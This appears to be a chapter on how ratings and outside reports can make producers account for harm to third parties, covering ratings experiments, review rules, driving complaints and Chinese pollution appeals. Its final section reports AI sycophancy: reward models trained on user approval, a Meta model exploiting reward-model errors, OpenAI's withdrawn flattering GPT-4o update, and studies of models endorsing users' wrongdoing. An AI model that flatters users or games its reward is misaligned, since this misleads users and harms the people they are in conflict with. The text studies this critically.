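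### Why separate ratings need enough green buyers

Suppose buyers see separate ratings for quality and harm, and the producer stops avoiding harm. Once a report reveals this, green buyers leave permanently. Regular buyers see a perfect quality rating next to an imperfect harm rating, conclude that the product is good, and keep buying.

A clean producer earns 35 points a round, which is 60 in revenue minus 15 for quality and 10 for producing cleanly. If 10% of buyers are green, a known polluter still sells to the other 90% and earns an average of 54 points a round, or 39 after quality costs. Polluting is then more profitable every round, even after everybody knows about it.

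The producer makes both investments only if

share of green buyers ≥ c(1 − de) / (dp(1 − e))

Here c is the cost of avoiding harm and p is the price, both as fractions of what a good product is worth to the buyer. The discount factor d is the value today of one point earned next round, and e is the chance that a failure goes unreported.

With c = 0.1, d = 0.875, p = 0.6 and e = 0.1, the numerator is 0.1 × (1 − 0.0875) = 0.09125 and the denominator is 0.875 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.4725, so the threshold is about 19%.

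The formula compares an immediate saving with a later loss. Polluting in one round saves the producer 10 points. There is a 90% chance that a report reveals the pollution, and from then on the producer loses the green buyers' money but saves 10 points a round. At a discount factor of 0.875, one point in every future round is worth 7 points today, so each point lost per round reduces the producer's expected payoff by 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 points.

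| Green buyers | Clean producer earns per round | Known polluter earns per round | Expected future loss from polluting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 39 | None |
| 20% | 35 | 33 | 12.6 |
| 30% | 35 | 27 | 50.4 |

At 20%, the future loss slightly exceeds the 10 points saved, so the producer stays clean. If the participants in Bartling's market are a guide, an honest label might be enough in Switzerland but would be borderline in China. But a market share of 50% doesn't mean that half the buyers would refuse the harmful product at any price, as the model's green buyers do.

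The threshold also depends on honest reporting. Auditors paid by Gujarat's factories seem to have left about 88% of violations unreported. At that rate, the threshold rises from 19% to about 37%.

### What a flawed combined rating hides

When a rating combines quality and pollution, a polluter can no longer show regular buyers a perfect quality score. An imperfect average could belong to a producer that makes good shirts but pollutes the river, or to one that keeps the river clean but makes shirts that fall apart. Regular buyers don't care about the river, but they care a lot about whether the shirts are good, and they can't tell that from the average.

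A buyer who pays 60 points for something worth either 100 or nothing needs at least a 60% chance that it is good. Suppose buyers think the two kinds of flawed producer are equally common. The chance of good quality is then about 50%, so they don't buy. The polluter loses both regular and green buyers, and so loses its whole 35 points a round. Polluting saves it 10 points, but the expected future loss is about 220. Avoiding harm can therefore be profitable even if there are no green buyers.

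This works only if buyers are suspicious enough of a flawed rating. If they think that 80% of flawed producers make good products and pollute, they will keep buying. The producer can then even neglect quality for a while without losing them, which saves 25 points a round instead of 10. Under these beliefs, the condition in de Haan and Knutsen's appendix guarantees both investments only if about 48% of buyers are green, compared with 19% with separate ratings.

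That second case seems more realistic in many markets. Firms have always had a commercial reason to make good products, but few have had much reason to keep a river clean while neglecting their products. A shopper who sees a middling combined rating might reasonably guess that pollution is the problem and buy the shirt anyway. De Haan and Knutsen accept that their model doesn't give a clear prediction for combined ratings and shows only that producers may make both investments even without green buyers.

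### The Oslo experiment

De Haan and Knutsen tested product ratings that include pollution with 240 people at BI Norwegian Business School in Oslo in autumn 2022. They had registered the design that August as *Reducing Negative Production Externalities Using Integrated Consumer Ratings* (2022). Participants were split into 40 groups of three producers and three buyers. Half the groups used separate ratings and half used a combined rating.

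A session lasted about 48 rounds, and the researchers reset the ratings three times. After the fifth round of each stretch, there was an 87.5% chance of another round before the next reset, so producers never knew exactly when their reputation would stop mattering. The ratings contained no errors. Each producer who didn't avoid harm saved 10 points, while all six people in the group lost about 8.3 points each, or 50 in total.

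| | Separate ratings | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|
| Producers invested in avoiding harm | 58% | 73% |
| Producers invested in quality | 74% | 68% |
| Buyers bought the product | 72% | 73% |
| Average payoff (points) | 20.7 | 23.2 |

Only the difference in avoiding harm was statistically significant. It was largest in the third stretch (55% versus 81%), so it didn't come from early confusion about the rules.

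With separate ratings, buyers responded to quality and ignored harm. A quality rating 10 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, raised the chance of a purchase by about 8 percentage points. A harm rating 10 points higher lowered it by half a percentage point, which is probably noise. With the combined rating, a score 10 points higher raised the chance of a purchase by about 6 percentage points, so buyers who had no interest in the harm rewarded producers for avoiding it.

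But the same buyers now rewarded quality much less. A rough calculation, which treats these relationships as straight lines, shows how much:

| Never making this investment | Cost saved per round | Sales income lost per round, separate ratings | Sales income lost per round, combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 15 | About 50 | About 19 |
| Avoiding harm | 10 | None | About 19 |

The combined rating gives producers an incentive to avoid harm but weakens their incentive to make good products. Investing in quality is still profitable, but only barely. The six-point fall in quality investment could be due to chance, but given the margin of error, the true fall could also be as large as 16 points. De Haan and Knutsen conclude that combining the ratings clearly did not undermine the incentive for quality, but 20 groups on each side of the comparison are too few to establish that.

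This also helps explain why payoffs barely changed. By the researchers' figures, each investment in avoiding harm adds 40 points to the group's total, and each good product sold adds 85. The rise in harm avoidance therefore added about 6 points per producer per round, and the fall in quality could have removed about 5. If the pollution had hurt 60 people instead of six, each by the same amount, the gain would have been far larger than the loss.

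De Haan and Knutsen were puzzled that 58% of producers' decisions avoided harm even when buyers didn't reward it. They suggest that producers either overestimated how much buyers cared or wanted to be generous. A simpler reason may be that producers had little to gain by polluting. A producer who polluted saved 10 points but lost 8.3 as a member of the group, a net gain of only 1.7 points, and it took very little generosity to give that up. A dye works whose managers live far from the river would have a much stronger reason to pollute.

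The Oslo result may make shoppers look more indifferent to pollution than they are. Buyers saw the product only after the harm had happened, so refusing a good product meant giving up 40 points without sparing anyone that round, although it might have discouraged pollution later. In Bartling's experiment, buyers could choose a less harmful product instead of going without, and many Swiss buyers did. Shoppers usually have that choice too.

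### A second study without pollution

The 2025 *Management Science* version of *Product Ratings and Externalities* adds a second study. Across both studies, combining the ratings significantly increased investment in the additional attribute, and the ratings still encouraged high quality.

The second study appears to be *Follow up sessions 2024 to Reducing Negative Production Externalities Using Integrated Consumer Ratings*, which de Haan and Knutsen registered in September 2024. They planned to recruit 100 to 150 people. The design removes the pollution and gives producers a choice of two neutral features, "Attribute A" and "Attribute B". Every buyer earns 100 points from a product with A. Only "niche" buyers, about one in ten, lose 50 points if they buy from a producer who hasn't invested in B. B costs most producers 10 points, but about one producer in ten can supply it for free.

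This is a cleaner test of the mechanism because producers no longer share in any harm they cause. If the price was still 60 points, 10% of niche buyers is also well below the 19% required under separate ratings, so a strategic producer with those ratings should skip B.

But nobody outside the sale is harmed in this design. Attribute B could represent wheelchair access as easily as clean production, and the people who benefit from it are clients. The second study therefore supports the broader claim that combined ratings can make producers attend to something most clients ignore. The evidence about harm to third parties still comes from the first experiment.

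### Who scores the harm, and how much it counts

In the Oslo experiment, a computer with exact data on what each producer had done reported the harm. De Haan and Knutsen suggest that in a real market, a qualified agency could estimate the harm, and the rating could be a weighted average of the agency's score and buyers' feedback. Some governments already publish data on factories' pollution, which could be a starting point. But inspecting thousands of small sellers would cost a lot, and the agency would need to be independent of the producers it scores, as the experience with auditors in Gujarat showed.

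Someone also has to choose the weights. In the earlier formula, the weight on harm depends on what the client gains, notices and minds, but the platform can set it directly in a combined rating. The Oslo figures give a rough idea of which weights would work. If harm counted for only a fifth of the rating, a producer who always polluted would lose about 8 points of sales income a round and save 10, so polluting would be profitable. If harm counted for 70%, always neglecting quality would cost about 11 points in sales and save 15, so selling shoddy products would be profitable. A harm weight between roughly a quarter and three-fifths would make it worthwhile to invest both in quality and in avoiding pollution. Buyers would probably respond more strongly to a rating that gave quality more weight, so the real limits would differ.

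The right range also depends on each producer's costs, which a platform doesn't know. If avoiding harm cost 25 points instead of 10, no weight would work with these figures. And if reducing harm costs less than improving quality, a producer can raise its rating most cheaply by cleaning up the river and leaving the shirts as they are.

### Buyers who want the rating taken apart

De Haan and Knutsen say their proposal is related to Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics about choosing what information to reveal so that people act in a desired way. A combined rating puts pressure on polluters because regular buyers can't tell what is wrong with a flawed producer, though they have good reason to find out.

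In the earlier example, a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a flawed producer makes good products, so she doesn't buy and gains nothing. If she could learn the truth first, she would buy half the time and gain 40 points each time, so the information is worth 20 points to her on average, a third of the price. On a real platform, she could often get it for free from written reviews. If fifty people say that the shirt fits well and has lasted for years, the low rating must be about the river, and a regular buyer will order the shirt. To prevent this, the platform would also have to hide the reviews, and a rival website could still publish ratings of quality alone.

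De Haan and Knutsen hope to test what happens when buyers can pay to learn what goes into the combined rating. Until someone tests this, the 15-point gain applies only to buyers who can't find out.

A single overall rating is also less useful to buyers who want different things. In an online experiment in *Beyond the Stars* (2026), such a rating raised earnings when buyers had the same tastes, but not on average when their tastes differed. Ratings filtered by type of buyer restored the gain. Filtering shirt ratings this way would let regular buyers see ratings from people like themselves, who rate only the shirt. They would choose better, and polluters who make good shirts would regain customers.

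Producers in the experiment couldn't change their prices, but a real polluter with a flawed rating could offer a discount. A buyer who sees a 50% chance of a product worth 100 points will pay up to 50 for it. At a price of 49, the polluter earns 34 points a round after paying for quality, one less than a clean producer. Polluting then saves 10 points and reduces expected future earnings by about 6, instead of 220. Competition between sellers, which the researchers also list for future tests, could make such discounts common. It could also strengthen the combined rating, as de Haan and Knutsen expect, because a buyer who distrusts one seller could switch to another with a better score.

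The proposal is least promising when clients want the harm. Regular buyers in the model are indifferent to pollution, but drivers with dirty cars want a lenient garage. Suppose a platform averaged drivers' reviews with an official measure of how many dirty cars each garage passed. Those drivers could find a lenient garage by looking for one with excellent customer reviews but a mediocre overall rating.

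## Reports from outsiders: driving complaints and pollution appeals

De Haan and Knutsen's combined rating would need an agency to measure the harm to outsiders. Outsiders could also report the harm themselves. A family living above a restaurant, for example, knows better than any diner how loud the kitchen fan is at midnight. But review sites mostly accept reviews only from customers, and consumer law encourages this.

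### Who may post a review

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, had experience with the business, or had the experience described. It defines a consumer as someone who "purchased, used, or otherwise had experience with" a product, service or business. A family kept awake by a restaurant's fan has arguably had experience with the restaurant. The ban on fake reviews applies only to businesses, so a neighbour who posts an honest complaint doesn't break it. But the rule doesn't require any site to publish that complaint. A shop that claims to show all its reviews can still leave out those that are "wholly unrelated" to what it sells, as long as it treats praise and criticism alike.

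The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/2161 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires traders that show reviews to tell readers whether and how they ensure that the reviews come from people who "actually used or purchased" the product. Traders can't claim that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check. According to the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Consumer reviews*, the duty also covers reviews of related matters such as delivery times. A site could still publish neighbours' comments, but it would have to list them separately if it advertised its reviews as coming from real customers. Many sites don't seem to check carefully. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU warns firms over misleading online consumer reviews* reports that authorities in 26 member states screened 223 major websites and couldn't confirm that 144 of them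 were doing enough.

Yelp's *Content Guidelines* are stricter than either law. Reviewers must describe their own experience, not something they heard from a partner or saw in the news. They shouldn't review competitors or write about a firm's employment practices or other matters outside "the core of the consumer experience". The family upstairs could review a meal they ate at the restaurant, but a review of its fan would probably break the guidelines.

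There are good reasons for these restrictions. Fake praise misleads customers, and it can also "divert business away from honest competitors", as Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in NutraIngredients' *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024). Those competitors are third parties, so a customers-only policy protects some outsiders. It also makes sabotage more expensive, because on a site that checks purchases, a rival who wants to post 20 one-star reviews has to buy something 20 times.

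Review sites also have to deal with crowds reacting to the news. In 2015, an owner of Memories Pizza, an American restaurant, said it would refuse to cater a gay wedding, and within hours people who objected were posting on its Yelp page. Fortune (2015) counted 688 one-star and 188 five-star reviews on the page, plus 3,845 that Yelp had removed. People may have had good reason to be angry, but a reader couldn't distinguish a local couple from someone far away who had seen a headline. In 2025, Yelp removed more than 80,000 reviews from the pages of US businesses that had suddenly attracted public attention. It also removed over 193,700 reviews that users had reported, a quarter of which didn't describe a first-hand consumer experience.

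A receipt makes it easy to tell a real reviewer from an invented one, but a neighbour doesn't have a receipt. Some platforms take outsiders' complaints separately from reviews, as Airbnb does with neighbours. Two systems outside the review sites, driving complaints and pollution appeals, rely on outsiders much more heavily.

### The sticker on the back of the truck

Many trucks, vans and buses carry a "How's My Driving?" sticker with a phone number. Employees of a monitoring company answer the calls, record what happened, who is calling and the road conditions, and send the report to the fleet's operator. The operator usually investigates, and can retrain a driver or dismiss one who keeps attracting complaints. These reports come from people who haven't bought anything from the fleet, while a client whose goods arrived on time may know nothing about the driving.

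*"How's My Driving?" for Everyone (and Everything?)* (Strahilevitz, 2006) proposed putting a similar sticker on every vehicle in the United States. Strahilevitz, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that people drive aggressively partly because nobody on the road knows who they are. In one study he cites, drivers of convertibles behaved more aggressively with the top up than with it down. He wants to collect the remarks that other drivers make about bad driving, which otherwise reach only their passengers. In an experiment by Andrew McGarva and Michelle Steiner, a car pulled up behind each participant at a stop sign and honked, and three-quarters of the participants said something negative aloud.

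Under his plan, a driver who gets cut off would press a button on the dashboard, read out the other car's number and take a point off its record. Drivers could also award points for courtesy, and pedestrians and cyclists could phone in reports. Each driver would have a fixed number of points to use each month. Owners with more bad points than good ones would pay a civil fine, those with many good points would get a cheque, and insurers could use the records to set premiums.

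His main evidence comes from insurers that compared fleets before and after the fleets adopted the stickers. In the table, costs are either the total cost of crashes or the loss ratio, which is the cost of claims divided by premiums.

| Insurer | Fleets studied | Fall in crashes | Fall in costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanover | 11 fleets with 445 trucks | 22% | 52% (crash costs) |
| Fireman's Fund | – | 20% | – |
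| Reliance | – | – | 35% (crash costs) |
| John Deere Transportation | 63 companies | 33% | 45% (loss ratio) |
| Great West | 78 companies | 53% | 51% (loss ratio) |

These effects are large, but the evidence for them is weak. The John Deere and Great West studies, which found the largest falls in crashes, were unpublished, and Strahilevitz got them from Driver's Alert, a company in the sticker business. He knew of no peer-reviewed study and worried that someone might have suppressed unfavourable results. He also points out that fleets may have adopted other safety measures at the same time, or signed up after an unusually bad year. If a fleet that averages 20 crashes a year buys the stickers after a year with 28, a return to its average would be a 29% fall even if the stickers had no effect.

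Strahilevitz replies that all the available studies point the same way and that some insurers give discounts to fleets with stickers. A discount is better evidence than a sales brochure because the insurer is risking its own money. But the discount could also make sense if careful fleets are simply more likely to sign up.

People rarely call to report a truck's driving: in 1998, the food distributor Sysco's 3,000 trucks drew 435 reports, or about one per truck every seven years. Strahilevitz says that about 80% of fleet drivers rarely attract complaints while 10% to 20% attract them often, and he takes this as a sign that most calls are genuine. At Sysco's rate, though, chance alone would produce a similar split within a year. If the 435 calls were spread among the trucks at random, about 400 trucks would get at least one call and the other 87% would get none. About 30 trucks would get at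 least two, but only one or two would get three. A manager would therefore learn little from a truck's first complaint but a lot from its third.

The stickers could still work with so few calls, because a driver who knows that the number is on the back may be more careful. Most calls also report dangerous driving. Speeding, tailgating, weaving and unsafe lane changes made up 70% of calls at Driver's Alert, and compliments made up another 8%. When a driver speeds, people in the next lane may be frightened, and unlike Uber riders, they don't get a quicker trip in return.

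Extending the system to everyone would make false reports a bigger problem. Strahilevitz discusses a racist driver who takes points from Black and Asian motorists, and people who use the system to harass someone unpopular. The call centre would know who was reporting, and software could discount reports that don't fit a driver's record, as some online rating systems do. This filtering works best when there are many reports. It could also discard the only report about a normally careful driver who once forced a cyclist off the road, a drawback Strahilevitz accepts.

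A fleet manager can also ask the driver what happened, while a national call centre would have little reason to investigate a one-point deduction. Many deductions would come from annoyance rather than danger. For example, someone who drives at the speed limit with a queue behind them might lose quite a few points.

### Appeals about polluting factories in China

Much better evidence comes from China, where researchers could randomly choose which polluters would face complaints. The government requires major polluting plants to run monitors that record their emissions hourly. At the start of 2020 the system covered 24,620 firms, which produced more than 75% of the country's industrial emissions. Anyone can look up the readings and the legal limits online. Even so, more than a third of the firms broke a limit in 2019.

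Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly divided these firms into three groups. One group, about one-seventh of the firms, faced no complaints from the experiment. In the other two, a citizen volunteer complained whenever a firm broke a limit between May and December 2020, up to once a week per firm. For about five-sevenths of all firms, the volunteer complained privately, either to the local environmental regulator by direct message, website or hotline, or to the firm itself by phone. For about one-seventh, the volunteer posted a complaint with nearly the same wording on Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the regulator.

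The table gives the estimated effect on violations, with the daily rates also converted into days per year.

| Type of appeal | Chance of a violation on a given day | Days in violation per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94% | 3.4 |
| Private | 0.71% | 2.6 |
| Public | 0.36% | 1.3 |

Private appeals cut violations by about 24% and public ones by about 62%. Public appeals also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in firms' smoke by 12.2% and a standard measure of organic pollution in their waste water by 3.7%. Private appeals had no statistically detectable effect on either measure.

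Firms could respond quickly because almost all the large ones already had the equipment they needed, though some had been switching it off to save energy. If firms that faced public appeals turned it back on, that would explain why their emissions more often fell below 40% of the limit instead of settling just under it.

### Why public appeals did more

Officials at two local environmental bureaus told the researchers that one of their main aims was to prevent unrest over pollution, which had led to several bureau directors losing their jobs. The officials also wanted the local economy to grow, so they had a reason to be lenient with a factory until the public noticed its pollution.

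Buntaine and colleagues tested this by paying a company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the public posts, while the other half averaged less than one. The extra attention raised the chance of a reply by about 6 percentage points, from 15.5%, and roughly doubled the average length of the response. It also raised the chance of a documented inspection by more than 60%. In the 2024 version of the paper, they conclude that public appeals shift regulators' attention from economic growth towards avoiding unrest.

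The evidence for other explanations was weaker. Public posts didn't prompt other citizens to file more complaints. In some private messages, volunteers threatened to go to a higher level of government, but regulators did no more in response to these than to the others. Several private complaints about the same violation had no more effect than one, although the researchers didn't randomise that comparison. Firms that sold finished goods had more of a public image to protect, but they didn't respond consistently more than other firms. The pressure therefore seems to have come from regulators, not from the firms' clients.

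The test with likes measured regulators' actions but not factories' emissions. The likes were bought, which a rival factory could also do, and the Federal Trade Commission's rule bans the sale of fake likes for commercial purposes. In the experiment, the likes drew attention to a violation that a monitor had already recorded, but bought likes would be more dangerous if they drew attention to a false accusation.

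Regulators might also have neglected other factories while they dealt with the ones in the posts. To check this, the researchers assigned 95% of firms to the treatment groups in some cities and 70% in others. Firms that faced no appeals didn't pollute detectably more in the 95% cities than in the 70% cities. Sulphur dioxide in the air was about 3.5% lower in the 95% cities, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

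Buntaine and colleagues estimate that public appeals against every violation would cut violations across China by more than half. But only one firm in seven faced public appeals in the experiment, and officials might stop worrying about such posts if they received dozens every day.

### What an outsider's report needs

The two systems meet the same five requirements in different ways.

| Requirement | Driving sticker | Public pollution appeal |
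|---|---|---|
| An identifiable source | Number on the vehicle | Firm's name beside each reading |
| A harm people can perceive | Tailgating or swerving | Reading above a published limit |
| Someone who bothers to report it | Angry or frightened road users | Volunteers recruited for the experiment |
| A way to test the report | Employer's investigation | Monitor's record and an on-site test |
| Someone with the power and a reason to act | Employer, who pays for crashes | Local regulator, who fears unrest |

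Ordinary complaints often fail because nobody knows who caused the harm. During the eight months of the experiment, other Chinese citizens filed 271,859 pollution complaints, but only 5,478, or 2%, were explicitly about violations by the monitored firms. Most described a bad smell or dirty water, often with a photo but no named source. The bureaus' internal rules don't require them to act on a complaint they can't connect to a source. The people downstream of the man with the van would have the same problem identifying the source. Someone who gets a harmful message from an AI agent may not know whose agent it is either, which makes AI incidents harder to report.

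Even when the source is obvious, few people will report a small harm. Calling about a truck takes time and earns the caller nothing, and Strahilevitz thinks people do it mainly out of anger and concern for safety. Few people would get angry about the three seconds that one Uber ride might add to their trip, so sticker-style reports would miss most of the congestion. They would also miss delayed harm, such as antibiotic resistance.

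The Chinese experiment avoided the problem of motivation by organising the work. Twelve students spent four to five hours a day checking readings, or roughly two and a half hours for each confirmed violation if they worked every day. Volunteers then filed the complaints. The researchers say a promising next step is to find out how to get more citizens to take part without such help.

Checking mattered because the raw data included many false alarms. Of the 12,596 violations in the data, the students confirmed only 5,366. For example, some monitors kept running after production had stopped and gave abnormally high readings in the still air. An honest citizen who complained about every high reading would have wrongly accused many firms, and a malicious one could have picked out false alarms at a competitor's plant. Driving complaints often have no record to check, so it is one person's word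 against another's unless complaints accumulate.

Finally, whoever receives the report needs a reason to act on it. A fleet operator has one when the complaint is about dangerous driving, because crashes raise its insurance costs. It has less reason to act on a complaint that a truck idles under someone's bedroom window every morning, because stopping this would save only a little fuel. Chinese officials responded to Weibo posts about pollution because unrest threatened their careers. Officials with safer jobs or a friendlier relationship with the factory might ignore the same posts.

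### Disclosure when nobody can perceive the harm

Someone who lives near a factory can't tell by smell whether its smoke contains 90% or 110% of the legal limit of sulphur dioxide. Mandatory disclosure lets them look it up. The United States has required firms to publish their toxic emissions since the 1980s, through the Toxics Release Inventory. Canada, India and Indonesia have set up their own programmes, according to Buntaine and colleagues. China's hourly data are especially useful to people who want to complain, because they identify the firm and show its reading next to the limit.

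After pollution data is published, someone else still has to read it and act on it. China had published the hourly readings for years before the experiment, and the firms that faced no appeals kept breaking the limits.

The readings also must not be falsified, as many of those from Gujarat's factory-paid auditors were. In China, a team chosen by the environment ministry installs the monitors, and cameras record them around the clock. Buntaine and colleagues checked whether appeals led to more signs of tampering, such as missing hours of data or unusually low readings, and found no increase. But the system covers only large polluters, and it tracks three air pollutants and two measures of water pollution. A dye works can discharge some other chemical into the river while its online readings stay within every limit.

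## AI advice: users prefer the model that takes their side

Suppose a man borrows his sister's car, returns it with an empty tank and shouts at her when she complains. He describes the row to a chatbot, which replies that he was under a lot of stress and had every right to be upset. He feels better and gives the reply a thumbs-up. He is the client, the AI model is the provider, and his sister is the third party. She is still waiting for an apology. She doesn't know he consulted a chatbot, and she can't look up what it told him the way people who live near a Chinese factory can look up its emissions.

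Drivers who return to a lenient garage bring it more business. A thumbs-up can likewise bring an AI model more business, but the company may also use that rating to train the next version, which then advises millions of people who never rated anything.

### How approval becomes training

After a language model has learned to write from large amounts of text, companies train it further on which replies to give. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the main step. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them using reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The company chooses the signals and how much each one counts. They include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

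Companies learn what people like in two main ways. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply, or somebody sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. That person may be a user or a paid annotator. People can't score the millions of replies that a model writes during training, so the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. A standard version gives each reply a score such that

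chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose people choose a flattering reply over a candid one 60% of the time. The formula then scores the flattering reply about 0.41 points higher. Training the model for a higher score amplifies this mild preference. Companies usually add a penalty for moving too far from the old model. In a common version, training that runs its full course multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(gap/β), where gap is the difference in scores and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that used to flatter half the time would now do it 98% of the time, even though people chose the candid reply 40% of the time. In practice, companies combine several signals, which can limit this effect.

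Meta found that thumbs-up data can mislead even a company whose main aim is to please users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators' choices between pairs of replies provided the main reward. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but judged them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries and flattery are common, so the thumbs-up predictor learned to reward flattery. Users also rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so the predictor favoured long answers. That second bias would matter to the sister, because "What does she say happened?" is a clarifying question. Meta kept the two predictors only to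 help rank sample replies for the training data.

Even the main reward went wrong once, on the model's twelfth version. The reward model scored that version's replies higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on real users' conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But when Meta tested the version on users, a measure of how deeply they engaged fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and they now aim to keep such win rates below 65%. Meta could spot this failure because users engaged less. If a model had kept users chatting by taking their side against their relatives, the same test would have shown an improvement.

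### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), but it can't say how much the ratings contributed.

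Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, so it followed the users' positive response and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

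User feedback also helped convince OpenAI over the following weekend that something was wrong. Late on Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users can therefore help correct a model when its flattery becomes embarrassing, but they have less reason to complain when it agrees in a sensible tone that, for example, their sister overreacted.

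### Eleven models and three experiments

The best evidence on such quarrels comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11,587 questions and statements to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. For each model, they calculated an action endorsement rate, the share of its explicit verdicts on users' conduct that were favorable. If a model approves 30 times, disapproves 20 times and takes no clear position 50 times, its rate is 60%.

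Across three sets of prompts, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, because 49 is about the average of the three gaps. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people's replies endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had blamed the writer, and the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of these.

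That last figure sounds worse than it is because it leaves out replies without a clear verdict. A typical model gave an explicit verdict on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements, so it openly approved of roughly one in ten of the total. The Reddit result is harder to discount.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in one of four disputes, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The table compares people who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

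| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Repair meant apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Neither the tone of the reply nor its label changed these effects. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

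Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality (about half a point to a point on a seven-point scale) and were about 13% more willing to use the flattering model again. In the earlier formula, the client's gain (b) is the pleasure of hearing that he was right. His chance of noticing the slant (s) seems low, since participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The harm weight is therefore probably positive for quarrels like these. This evidence comes from actual ratings, whereas the garage studies had to infer drivers' preferences from where they took their cars.

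### What the other person loses

If the brother damages a relationship that he values, he harms himself as well as his sister, but she gets none of the pleasure of being flattered. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. If people behaved this way in real quarrels, flattering replies would leave 25 more people in every hundred without an apology or admission of fault. Cheng and colleagues also found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

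The other people in these disputes did not take part in the study, though, and the researchers measured what users intended to do, not what they did or how it affected anyone else. The live chats also had no community verdict on who was at fault. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, and a critical model could have talked them into apologising to someone who had treated them badly.

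There is some evidence that people act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. One young man interviewed for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) said he consulted ChatGPT before confronting somebody. ChatGPT agreed with him, and he went in feeling more confident that he was right.

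Other interviews are more encouraging. About half the participants in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) said AI had little or no effect on their relationships, and several said it had helped them see a conflict with a parent or partner differently. A chatbot can help the other person in a conflict if it asks about that person's side.

The *Science* experiments also gave participants only approval or criticism, never a neutral reply, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic model blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's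 perspective. This is real counter-evidence, but perhaps weaker than it looks, because Cheng's team had found that people often read neutral replies as approval, in which case both groups would have felt supported. Either way, the sister would do better if her brother used a model that would criticise him.

Ibrahim and colleagues did find a drawback for users over a longer period. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic model were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions afterwards than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. The likely reason is that their friends and relatives no longer seemed much more understanding than the chatbot. The researchers again questioned only the users.

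In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three models without labels and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model, and they tended to say that it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging model tended to say that its advice was the most objective.

### Newer models and both sides of a quarrel

The models in the *Science* paper included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now old. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave each model two versions of each of 1,000 Reddit disputes, one told by each side, and asked whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. A model that cleared both people had agreed with whoever was asking.

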